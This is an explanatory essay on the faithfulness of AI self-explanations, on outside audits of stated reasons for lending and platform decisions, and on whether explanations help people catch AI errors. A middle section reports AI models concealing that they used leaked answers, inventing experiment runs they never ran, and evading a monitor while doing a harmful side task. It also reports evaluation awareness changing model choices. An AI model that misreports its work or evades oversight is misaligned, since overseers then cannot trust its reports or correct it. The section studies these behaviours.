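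A model's explanation can also be false when there is nothing to conceal. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the approximate sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing the 5 and carrying the 1.

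That explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but not the way the model added them. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and had learned to perform it separately. The false explanation does no harm here because anyone can check that the sum is 95. A loan decision can't be checked this way. "Her savings are too low" may be a legitimate reason to refuse an applicant even if the model responded to something else.

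Herrewijnen and colleagues give a general reason to expect such mismatches. A language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, and they argue that the model has no access to information about that process. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the lender may get an explanation of a decision the model would not otherwise have made.

### Predicting the next decision

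The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The study is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observer is another language model, called the predictor, which sees one case and the first model's answer. It then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it.

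They call the improvement the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here Acc is the share of correct predictions. If an explanation raises Acc from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is one third. A score of 1 means the predictor makes no mistakes once it has the explanation. A negative score means the explanation makes its predictions worse.

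Suppose the lender's language model followed the old rule and refused the woman because she had neither a job nor savings. The table shows how a predictor might forecast the decisions for the other three kinds of applicant if its initial guess is that only savings matter.

| Applicant | Actual decision | Prediction with no explanation | After "Her savings are too low" | After "She needs both a job and savings" |
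|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job only | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Savings only | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Both | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Correct predictions | | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first explanation is true but has an NSG of 0 because it doesn't correct the predictor's mistake. The second has an NSG of 1. The measure can therefore penalize an oversimplified explanation as well as a false one.

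Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on topics including heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. Both cases in each pair came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features, which kept the cases realistic. Five predictors judged every explanation.

Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. The result was similar when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

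Perfect scores were impossible because the models did not always answer consistently. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored an NSG of only 77.8%. The model's explanations scored 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Predictions got slightly worse, with the NSG falling from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, whose models do not write traces. This is evidence that a model's explanation draws on some inside information about itself. But the advantage is small, since an outside model that had seen only the case and the answer could supply most of the predictive value, perhaps because a competent reader can often guess why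 someone would give that answer.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues also counted the explanations after which all five predictors were wrong. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 13% for the smallest Gemma 3 model. For frontier models, the most capable at the time, it was about 7%, from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 8.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At 7%, a lender sending 10,000 letters would send 700 such explanations. This is only a rough estimate, because the tests used models from 2025 and did not include loans.

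One of these failures involved GPT-5.2 and a car about to hit pedestrians. Going straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

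Moral dilemmas like these had the lowest average NSG of any dataset, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. On the income data, explanations became more misleading when someone's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the most relevant features, rather than concealing social bias. That is mildly encouraging for lenders, though it does not show that a given model ignores an applicant's sex.

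### How both results can be true

An explanation can do well on the predictive test and still omit a decisive cue. Suppose the lender's language model normally approves anyone with enough savings, but also requires a job when the file contains a note from the branch manager urging caution. Its explanation, "She needs both a job and savings," perfectly predicts its decisions across all files that contain the note, so the NSG is 1. Yet the explanation omits the note, without which an applicant with savings but no job would have been approved.

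The predictive test misses the note's effect because it compares only cases that differ in the listed features. A cue test would detect that effect by removing the note, but it may show nothing about how well the explanation describes the role of savings.

The tests also sample different situations. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary features that a model has little reason to conceal, whereas cue tests use influences deliberately chosen because they would look bad in an explanation. Mayne and colleagues leave open how their results relate to cases in which a model might try to obscure its reasoning, and they describe their measure as an average that may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

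Mayne and colleagues think cue tests are becoming less useful because newer models change their answers less often in response to planted cues, which leaves researchers fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's 2025 statement about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the company did not have "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." Developers have since found other ways to look for undisclosed influences.

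### What Anthropic reports about its newer models

One of Anthropic's tests resembles a cue test under ordinary working conditions. The company gives a model a programming task in a workspace that contains the solution, for example in a newer version of the same software, and checks whether the model tells the user where the answer came from. Claude Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. The sample was too small to establish a difference from several earlier models, but the high rate suggests that cue tests can still detect undisclosed reliance on a cue when the cue is a useful shortcut. The test covers only the final message, so the model may have disclosed the source more often in its reasoning traces.

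Anthropic uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity at a particular word into an English description. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that in its "runs" the second strategy won decisively, although the model had no means of running anything. The tool described the model's activity at those words as inventing an account of an experiment.

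In other transcripts, the model left out a caveat that, according to the tool, the model considered important, or reasoned at length about a harmful action that it seemed to have already decided to take. These findings show that such behavior occurs, but they don't show how often, because Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. The tool's descriptions are also generated text and could be unfaithful too. The invented test runs are the best-supported example because the session record alone proves that no run took place.

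A later card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card's figures on whether models recognise that they are being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural tests of Mythos 5.2, internal readouts linked such recognition to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A model may or may not mention this influence in its text. The 43% figure shows that such influence is common, but cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how it changed the models' behaviour, or by how much.

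Reasoning traces may also be getting harder to use. Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos 5's traces as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than those of previous models. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at controlling what its trace contains. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

In another experiment, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, which was another Claude model. Mythos succeeded in about 25% of attempts when its reasoning was hidden from the monitor, and in 16–17% when the monitor could read it. But Mythos wrote very little reasoning even at the highest effort setting, and it did about as well with reasoning switched off. A reasoning trace with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that nothing suspicious influenced the result.

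### Using a model's account in a decision record

EU and American law require a lender's letter to give the true reason for a decision, and a language model's own account does not prove that the letter does so. The lender can still keep that account in the decision record, as long as the record states whether it is a trace, a summary or a later explanation. Otherwise, a reviewer might mistake a summary for the full trace and conclude that the model never considered the manager's note, when the summary had left it out.

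A reason that appears in a trace deserves more weight than the absence of one. If an applicant's surname is listed in the trace as counting against her, the lender has good cause to investigate, even though that sentence may have had no effect on the decision. The lender learns very little if the trace doesn't mention her surname. Claims about work done need to be checked separately against the software's records. "I compared the form with her bank statements" is believable only if those records show that the model opened the statements.

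Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate instead of as reports of the model's reasoning. If the model writes that an applicant's employment contract ends in March, a credit officer can check the contract. If the date is right, the officer can base a decision on it, even if it wasn't the real reason for the model's answer. This works only if the officer actually makes the decision. For high-stakes, fully automated decisions, Herrewijnen and colleagues consider self-explanations useful for later audits but insufficient without stronger guarantees and monitoring.

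A lender that lets the language model decide needs to test the stated reasons before it puts them in a letter. The explanation is a list of what to test first. The lender can try the combinations of job and savings as it would with any other model, but it must run each one several times to allow for random variation. It should also try removing details missing from the explanation, such as the applicant's surname and the manager's note, because the model is least likely to report those influences.

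It is safer to give the language model less to explain. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose using it to put the output of a more faithful method into plain words, with a fixed format and a check afterwards, since it may otherwise omit or invent causes. If the lender's points card made the decision and showed that the woman lacked the two points she needed, one for a stable job and one for enough savings, the language model would only have to write the letter. A simple program could then check that the letter gives both reasons before the lender sends it.

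## Whether an outsider can find out that an explanation is false

Testing an explanation requires running the model, which the lender has. The lender also holds the applicants' data, chooses the explanation method and writes the letter. The woman it refused has only the letter and her own papers. If she suspects that the reason is false, the obvious party to ask is the lender that gave it to her.

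### When the explainer has something to lose

An engineer who explains a model in order to debug it wants the explanation to be right. A bank explaining why it refused a loan may not, because the customer could use the explanation to challenge the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are useful in the first situation, which they call cooperative, and "either trivial or harmful" in the second, which they call adversarial.

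A provider can deliberately stage explanations to hide a model's bias. But even an honest lender has to choose a method, a model and often a comparison group, and each choice can change the reasons it gives. Using German credit records with 20 features per person and a common type of complex model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A lender that needs one for its letter to an applicant can pick whichever is least likely to cause trouble.

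Switching to another model also changes which counterfactuals work. Fewer than half of those that worked for a set of boosted decision trees worked for logistic regression on the same records.

Outsiders can learn little from an explanation itself about whether it is false. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so it learned nothing about the disease. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

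People normally learn whether to trust someone's explanations by dealing with that person repeatedly and checking what they say. A mechanic who invents faults loses customers. But someone who is refused a loan may never deal with the lender again, so the lender loses little by giving a false reason.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. This is convincing for feature attributions, which depend on what the method measures, but some other explanations can still be refuted. For example, "We would have approved you with a job and $5,500 in savings" is either true or false of a particular model. The lender can still choose which true statement to send, and a test for falsehood will not show that the statement is selective. The US duty on lenders to give every principal reason narrows that choice but does not remove it.

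### What one applicant can check

The woman the lender refused can check whether the letter describes her correctly. If the lender writes that she has no savings but she has $1,000, she has found an error. She may also hold two documents that contradict each other, as CK did in the Austrian phone case. She can also meet the stated conditions and apply again, but that may take a year, and the lender may have changed its model by then.

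A loan applicant cannot tell from one decision whether the lender used a factor it did not mention. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the applicant's position with that of someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who refuses people because of their skin colour will give another reason, such as the colour of their shoes. The person can check the colour of their shoes, but not whether the bouncer refuses everyone who wears shoes of that colour.

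A single decision by the lender rules out little. Applicants either have a job or don't, and either have savings or don't, so there are four kinds of applicant and 16 possible rules that consider only those two facts. Eight of these rules refuse someone who has neither, so the woman's refusal is compatible with eight rules that ignore her sex. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that, in general, one yes-or-no decision fits exactly half of the rules that do not use the hidden factor.

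### Comparing answers across people

The person at the nightclub learns much more by watching someone else walk in with the same shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair. If $x_l$ stands for all the inputs that the lender admits to using, and $C$ for its decision, two applicants form an incoherent pair when

$$x_l^1 = x_l^2 \quad\text{and}\quad C(x^1) \neq C(x^2)$$

Suppose the lender secretly drops the job requirement for men:

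| Applicant has | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Refused | Refused |
| Job only | Refused | Refused |
| Savings only | Refused | Approved |
| Both | Approved | Approved |

The refused woman could compare letters with a man who also has neither savings nor a job, and they would find nothing wrong. Only a woman and a man who both have savings but no job would discover the contradiction. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that at least one incoherent pair always exists if a hidden factor affects any decision, so someone who could compare every possible applicant would find it. With many inputs, comparing them all is impossible, so a tester has to sample.

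If each matched pair has a chance $p$ of revealing a contradiction, the chance that $n$ independent pairs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For the secret rule above, $p$ is 1/4 when the four kinds of applicant are equally common, so 17 pairs bring the chance of missing the contradiction below 1%.

Realistic models can be much harder to catch. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records and set aside 50 customers as test cases. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as the factors a lender might want to hide. They gave each test customer the other customers' values for these factors, changed nothing else, and counted how often the prediction changed. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

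| Factor changed | Predictions that changed | Pairs for a 1% chance of missing it | Pairs for a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

Le Merrer and Trédan say the numbers in the last column are needed for 99% confidence, but they correspond to 99.9%. (They also list the figures for employment and age the other way round.) Detection therefore takes somewhat fewer pairs than they report, but 1,704 is still far more than an applicant could collect. A consumer organisation might collect that many if the lender had an online form that gave instant answers, but the lender could limit the number of queries or block the tester.

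An incoherent pair proves that something other than the admitted inputs affected the decision, but the tester still has to find out what. For example, the lender may have updated its model between the two applications. Even a long search that finds no incoherent pair does not prove that none exists, so an honest lender cannot use such a search to give the reassurance it would most like to offer.

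### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties if they already know the right answer. In the early years of Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button, advertisers chose who should see an ad by attributes such as age or interests. Anyone who bought an ad therefore knew the targeting and could compare it with the explanation Facebook gave the people who saw the ad.

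Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) audited Facebook's ad explanations in *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*. They built a browser extension that collected ads and explanations from volunteers, then ran ad campaigns aimed at those volunteers. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basic details such as age and location, an explanation named at most one of the targeting attributes the researchers had chosen, and some explanations mentioned attributes they had not chosen. A user could not have noticed either fault from the explanation. According to Le Merrer and Trédan, the same audit recorded up to 893 features used to place ads, so the one attribute named could be a very small part of why a user saw an ad.

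This kind of audit has since become harder. Meta, which owns Facebook, has shifted towards using AI to find audiences for advertisers, partly because new privacy rules reduced its access to user data. A researcher who buys an ad today may not know why a particular person saw it, because the researcher no longer chooses the audience.

### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

Advertisers can't tell researchers why TikTok showed a video in its ordinary feed, so researchers need test accounts whose whole history they control. If TikTok says it showed a video because the user commented on similar ones, but the account has never posted a comment, the explanation is false. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024) reported that many of TikTok's video explanations were generic and that some did not match what the user had done.

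An outsider using a test account can show that an explanation is false if it contradicts the account's history, but cannot confirm that an explanation consistent with that history is true. For example, an account that has liked cooking videos may be shown another one because it is popular nearby, even though the stated explanation is "you liked similar videos." Such audits also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results were difficult to reproduce and stayed valid only for a short time.

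### What European law asks of recommender systems

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems. Platforms must name the criteria that matter most and give the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them easily.

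This duty is to describe the system in general, so a platform can comply without explaining why it recommended any particular video. The article also doesn't give users a way to check the description. "We consider what you watch, like and share" could be accurate for almost any platform, and it is so vague that an incoherent pair could hardly show it to be false.

Enforcement in 2025 dealt mostly with issues other than false explanations. In June the European Commission made commitments by the shopping platform AliExpress binding, including some on the transparency of its recommendations. In October a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed that does not rely on profiling and to keep that choice in place. In December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. None of these cases decided whether a platform's stated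 reason for a recommendation was true, although the fine against X protects researchers, who are best placed to find out.

### What each kind of access can prove

How much an outsider can establish depends on what the lender or platform has to open up.

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether a stated condition holds, and whether matched people get different answers | Whether the same model made the original decision |
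| Model, code and data | Whether the lender ran its explanation method properly | Which of several defensible explanations it should have given |
| Confidential inspection | The same, including trade secrets | Whether the inspector judged the evidence well |
| Cryptographic proof | That a fixed model produced this output from this input | Whether a reason written by a language model is faithful |

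For the first row, Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model no longer needs the lender's explanations, because the examiner can look for discrimination directly with their own test cases. The lender has no interest in choosing explanations that would point to discrimination. This is sound advice for a regulator investigating bias, but it undervalues the letter as evidence. In a specific letter, the lender commits to a claim about one applicant, and if the claim is false, a regulator needs only a few queries to show it.

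An examiner who has the code and data can also retrain the model with other settings and check whether the lender tampered with its explanation program. Bordt and colleagues think such tests are powerful but doubt that examiners will have the resources to run them. Even an examiner with the resources could not easily object to a model that predicts well because another equally good model would have produced explanations less convenient for the lender. Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to forbid black boxes if society is unwilling to leave the lender any discretion.

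Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. External auditors are more independent but often begin work only after a system is in use, when it may already have harmed people. The EU AI Act requires an outside body to assess a high-risk system only in certain cases, such as biometrics.

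### Proving which model gave an answer

A regulator who queries a lender's model has to trust that it is the model that refused the woman. Le Merrer and Trédan hoped that cryptography could remove such doubt, and a prototype called FlashProve now does so for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the idea. The company that runs a model first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that binds it to a specific model. It then attaches a proof to each reply, and anyone can use the commitment to check that this model produced the reply. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they do not reveal the model's weights.

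Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports how much time, storage and computing FlashProve needs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or fragments of text, takes up 18.78 megabytes, and a client can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs is the most demanding step. It took about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

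The developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound. But they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running program match exactly.

Suppose the lender's language model writes, "We refused you because your savings are too low." A valid proof would show that the committed model wrote this sentence from a particular input, but not that low savings caused the refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 would have passed this check, because the model did write it. The applicant would also need to know that the input contained her whole file and no other material, such as a note from the branch manager.

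Proofs of this kind would be more useful for counterfactual explanations, whose truth depends only on the model's outputs. The lender could show that the refused woman needs both a job and savings, without revealing its scoring model, by attaching a proof to each of the four runs that establish this. A scoring model is tiny compared with Maverick, so the proofs should also take far less computation. Outputs alone could not prove that her lack of savings was the "main" reason for the refusal, because the lender would first have to define "main".

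### What a reviewer saw that the public did not

Many companies will allow an inspection only if the inspector keeps their secrets. Reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, show how such an inspection can work when a company describes its own systems. Like the lender, Anthropic knows far more than its readers and has an interest in what they conclude.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, concluded that there was a low risk of the company's models causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. They tentatively agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They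 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Examples withheld from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version could not have reached that conclusion. The examples lowered the reviewers' confidence in the monitoring but did not reverse their overall view of the risk.

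The terms of such a review determine how much readers can learn from it. Anthropic could veto this one or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

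More access did not lead to more published evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but no other outside expert can check METR's reading.

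The extra access affected METR's conclusions. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which drew on extensive private data, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement at all. Cotra points out that AI companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and doubts that safety standards can develop while the evidence stays hidden.

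This objection is weaker in lending if the lender's letter is specific. A court or data protection authority that examines the lender's secrets in private can test a specific claim on the model and publish a yes or no. If the lender has written only that it "considered several factors", the authority would have to form an opinion, and the applicant would have to trust that opinion.

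## Whether explanations and warnings help people catch errors

Authorities and courts examine few of the decisions that AI systems influence, so the lender's credit officer has to catch most wrong recommendations before a letter goes out, and the applicant has to notice when the explanation in the letter is less complete than it seems. Researchers can test whether explanations, warnings and sign-offs help by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they use it.

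### Two rates, counted separately

Suppose three credit officers each review 100 recommendations from a model. In each set, 90 are right and 10 are wrong, for example because the model mistook a permanent job for a temporary one.

| Officer's habit | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90 |
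| Checks the file | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 89 |
| Tosses a coin | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 50 |

The officer who checks the file catches eight of the ten errors, yet makes one fewer correct decision than the officer who accepts everything. Overall accuracy therefore does not measure whether an officer catches errors. That requires separate rates for accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice, which are 90% and 20% for the officer who checks. Each of the other two officers, who cannot tell good advice from bad, accepts both at the same rate.

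*Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls the rate at which people follow correct AI advice the hit rate, and the rate at which they follow wrong advice the false alarm rate. It counts only cases where the person's first judgement differed from the AI's, because someone who already agreed with the AI would otherwise seem to be relying on it. An explanation helps people catch errors if it lowers the false alarm rate without lowering the hit rate as much. If it raises both rates equally, it has only made people more compliant.

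### Why ratings are a poor substitute

It is much easier to ask people whether they trust a system or find its explanations helpful than to observe how they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends measuring reliance separately from trust, as observable behaviour, because trust may have little to do with how well the system performs in a particular case.

In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who rated their reliance on an AI system higher also followed its advice more often, but these ratings explained only about 18% of the variation. People with lower ratings made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

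*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, and adding a simple explanation that listed important features did not increase that influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

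Trust ratings can also hide errors. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied more than 200 people, who reported almost as much trust in wrong answers with persuasively framed explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones.

### The trial with 457 clinicians

In a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on a larger group of professionals, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions.

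All the clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline. They then assessed six with AI, including three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that the model relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps for biased models pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

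| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model, not the explanations, caused the 9.1-point drop in accuracy that Afroogh and colleagues report for biased AI with explanations. Their wording could suggest otherwise, because they give the figure shortly after stating that explanations can impair people's ability to detect errors. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) shows that the drop is measured from the 73% baseline. Accuracy fell further, by 11.3 points, when clinicians saw the biased predictions alone, so adding explanations reversed only a small part of the drop.

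The clinicians did worse than Jabbour had expected. The researchers had chosen heatmaps they considered obviously wrong, and thought clinicians would notice and stop relying on the model. Jabbour said afterwards that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heatmap over a patient's ribs shows that the model used that part of the image, and a busy reader may assume there was a good reason for this.

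The trial used an online survey, and its participants were younger than average, so the size of the effect could differ on a hospital ward. The trial is still unusually informative because it included wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a much more encouraging title, but that study included only correct advice, so anything that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have improved their accuracy.

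Explanations may also add little when the AI's advice is already good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

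### Fluent explanations of answers people cannot check

Language models explain their answers in ordinary prose, which is easier to follow than a heatmap. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such explanations help people who cannot work out the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each one eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

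The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments on both sides. The experiment measured how these texts affect readers, which does not depend on whether a trace is faithful.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points | "False trust" |
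|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

People accepted the most wrong answers after reading a one-sided argument and the fewest after reading arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

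Their figures do not support so sharp a contrast. Compared with people who saw no explanation, readers of traces accepted about as many wrong answers but many more right ones, and readers of summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The gap between the rates at which trace readers accepted right and wrong answers was as large as the gap for people who read arguments on both sides.

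The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure the group with no explanation did worst. Suppose people judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. With no explanation, they accept about 60 right and 54 wrong, so 47% of the accepted answers are wrong. With a one-sided argument, they accept more wrong answers (about 58) but also more right ones (about 74), so the share that is wrong falls to 44%. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write that one-sided arguments and traces increased false trust compared with no explanation.

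False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust in the group with no explanation would drop from 47% to 9%, although people would be no better at spotting errors. A lender comparing two explanation tools should therefore look at how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

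Each group also made only 100 judgements about wrong answers, so two groups could easily differ by 10 points by chance. The group shown arguments on both sides did 7 points better than the group shown no explanation. That is a reason to run a larger study, but it does not yet justify requiring lenders to provide such arguments.

Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time and the traces only 56.5%, even though a different model had written the arguments after the AI answered. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, whereas when they found it unhelpful, they accepted far fewer and judged 66.7% correctly. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings would have picked the one-sided arguments, even though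 participants accepted the most wrong answers when they saw those.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

An applicant needs to recognise what her letter does not tell her. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how well people do this with explanations of a credit decision. They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. Each saw three explanations of an applicant's low score: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same.

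The nine participants could read what each explanation showed, but when a question went beyond it, they rarely said they could not tell. Four treated the SHAP values as a guide to what would happen if Alex changed a feature. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual had mattered most to the original score. All nine tried to use the curves to rank the features by importance, for instance by looking for the steepest one.

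Seeing all three explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes, even though the explanations together contained the answers. Some people kept using their favourite explanation for every question and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation.

Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people. Everyone received either SHAP values or curves for two sample applicants, with a short note on what the explanation showed. Some could also question a chatbot. One version of the chatbot told them when the explanation could not answer their question, and why. The other version also offered a different explanation that could answer the question. The researchers took the chatbot away before testing everyone on two new applicants. The correct answer to six of the ten test questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

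| Help before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, SHAP values | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states the limits and offers another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With SHAP values, people's accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% with the note alone to 79.2% with the chatbot that stated the limits and 80.4% with the one that also offered another explanation. So people had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

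This is good evidence that stating an explanation's limits can help, and it supports using specific statements like those on an Explanation Card. But people who learned only the limits still missed half of the unanswerable questions about SHAP values and about two thirds of those about curves. People did better when they also got an answer to what they had wanted to know. So a letter telling the refused woman "These factors do not show what you should change" should also tell her what to change.

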